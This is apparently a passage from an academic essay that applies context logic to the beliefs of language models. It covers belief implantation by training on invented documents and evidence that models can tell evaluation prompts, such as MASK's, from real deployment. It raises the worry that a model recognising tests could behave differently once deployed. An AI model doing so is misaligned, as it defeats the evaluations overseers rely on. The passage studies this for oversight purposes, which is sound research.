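Smith and colleagues explain why this is harder to settle for a language model than for an animal. We usually infer beliefs from actions and goals, and an animal's goals, such as food and safety, are fairly clear. Nobody is sure what goals, if any, a language model has. A model that only talks also takes no other action that could contradict its words. An assistant with access to a server is easier to judge. If it starts to restore the log from a backup, that is evidence that it believes the log is gone.

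Context logic can describe beliefs that shift in this way. Cimatti and Serafini already used different contexts for one agent in different situations, so A could have one context for each prompt. The rules between those contexts are the difficult part, because a change of system prompt may replace A's belief without giving A any evidence about the log, and the inertia principle does not allow for that. Experiments, rather than logic, would have to establish which of A's beliefs survive which changes of prompt.

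Training a model to believe a claim does not avoid the problem either. Developers can train it on invented documents in which the claim is true. Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, and that checking whether it worked takes the same kind of questioning as for any other model.

### Knowing a test from the real thing

For an overseer, the most important change of situation is the move from testing to real use. If a model can tell the two apart, which is part of what researchers call situational awareness, its behaviour in a test may be poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

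There is some evidence that models can tell test prompts from real ones. Smith and colleagues showed several models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro only for the most likely job of each prompt's writer, it often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

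Both questions encourage the model to consider where the prompt came from, which it might not do unasked, though one of Gemini's answers suggests that it sometimes does. When a MASK prompt cast Gemini as a secret service agent questioned by the president about a security breach, it wrote a scene with stage directions, including the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse. This looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive anyone.

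In the overseer model, O's picture of A is the context OA. If O fills it with what A said during tests, O relies on the unstated lifting axiom that whatever A believes in a test it also believes in real use. If A can recognise tests, O has a reason to doubt that axiom. AOA, which is A's picture of O's picture of A, also becomes more complicated, because A may think that OA comes from tests that A did not treat as real use.
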